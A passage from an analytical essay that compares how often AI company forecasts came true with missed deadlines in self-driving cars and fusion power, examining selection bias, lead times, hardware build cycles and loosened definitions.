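Another problem is that some predictions were targets, meaning dates that companies set for their own work. Dropping the three AI targets, which were Brockman's brain-sized model, Hassabis's drugs and OpenAI's intern, barely changes the AI figures. But almost all the self-driving and fusion predictions were targets too, including those from Tesla, Ford, Lockheed, Helion and Commonwealth. Comparing only targets leaves just those three AI cases. None was met on a strict reading, though two were on a charitable one.

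The comparison group is also unfair to cars and fusion. It consists of promises that became famous, mostly because they failed, and includes none from Waymo, which has achieved the most in self-driving. Neuhauser notes that nearly every fusion developer except Helion has aimed for the 2030s at the earliest, so a table of passed deadlines leaves out the more cautious companies. Adding the two short-term promises that Musk kept would give the comparison group two successes in fourteen. Fame has similarly skewed the selection of AI predictions.

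Finally, the AI claims are more recent. Five of the twelve promises about cars and fusion have passed twice their allotted time, and none of the five had come true by that point. Only two unreached AI claims are that far past their deadlines, those about reliable computer use and AI writing 90 percent of code. If the other ten are still unreached at the end of 2028, the AI record will look much more like the record for cars and fusion.

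### Why AI claims might come true sooner

The AI claims had much shorter lead times, with a median of one year compared with about four and a half years for self-driving cars and fusion. Near events should be easier to predict, so this could explain a better record for AI. Among the AI claims, however, those with shorter lead times did worse. On strict readings, none of the eleven claims that allowed a year or less came true on time, while five of the ten longer ones did. If lead time made no difference, all five successes would fall among the longer claims only about one time in eighty.

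This counts against the idea that insiders predict best at short range because they have seen the next model. A short deadline leaves little room for setbacks. The longer claims also differed in what they required. Altman's prediction of programs that give medical advice required only that such programs exist, while many of the one-year claims required AI to do most of some job.

Regulation is another possible explanation, and Musk often named it as a condition for self-driving, but it doesn't explain Helion's missed date. Paleja (2026) reports in *US company gets approval to build the world's first fusion power plant* that American regulators group fusion with hospitals and particle accelerators, not nuclear reactors, and that Helion got the licences for its power plant in June 2026. By then, Polaris had been running for about a year and a half without producing net electricity. The obstacle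 may be the physics. Neuhauser describes two papers from 2026 that question Helion's approach, one of which found that a machine like Polaris probably couldn't release enough energy to make up for its losses. Helion answers that its design recovers energy much more efficiently than older estimates assume.

The need to build physical equipment explains more, mainly because it delays further attempts. Suppose each attempt has a one in three chance of success, so that success takes three attempts on average. A company that needs three years to build each machine should expect to wait nine years, while one that can train and test a new model every four months should expect to wait one year. Helion took about three years from announcing its date for Polaris to switching the machine on. AI companies released a long series of better models during the thirteen months covered by the Remote Labor Index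 results. Hassabis's claim, the only AI claim that depended on laboratories and clinical trials, missed its date and had a drift of 1, like Helion's.

Self-driving doesn't fit this explanation well, because Tesla can send new software to cars that its customers already own. Self-driving is hard because a car has to be right almost every time. Musk said in 2017 that nobody would be comfortable falling asleep in a car that crashed once in a thousand trips. In mathematics, by contrast, a system can fail many times and still succeed by producing one valid proof. Of the five AI claims that came true on a strict reading, four required only that some system be able to do something at all, and the fifth depended on a decision by Anthropic. The claims that required reliability, such as those about computer use and agents in the workforce, mostly remain unfulfilled, as claims about self-driving did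 for a decade.

Companies that control their own release schedule can also meet a date by releasing less. Tesla opened its Austin service in the promised month by putting a safety monitor in every car. OpenAI announced its research intern in the promised month after dropping the word "autonomous" from the description. Whether these predictions came true depends on whether the reduced version counts. Controlling the schedule helps less when the goal is a physical quantity, since a company like Commonwealth can choose when to switch SPARC on but not what value of *Q* it reaches.

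Definitions account for more of the difference than any other factor. Moving from strict to charitable readings turns eight AI misses into successes, but only one miss in cars and fusion. Terms like "join the workforce" and "intern" are open to more interpretations than "a million robotaxis." Some of the AI industry's apparent advantage therefore comes from vagueness, although claims as exact as 90 percent on SWE-bench also came true within a few months of their deadlines.

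Fusion companies can loosen their definitions as well. Helion said it stopped using "net electricity" because the term "was not well defined within the fusion industry", but Neuhauser points out that developers commonly use it to mean generating more electricity than the reactor consumes. If Polaris produces a little electricity while consuming far more, Helion will have met its new goal without fulfilling the promise it made in 2021.
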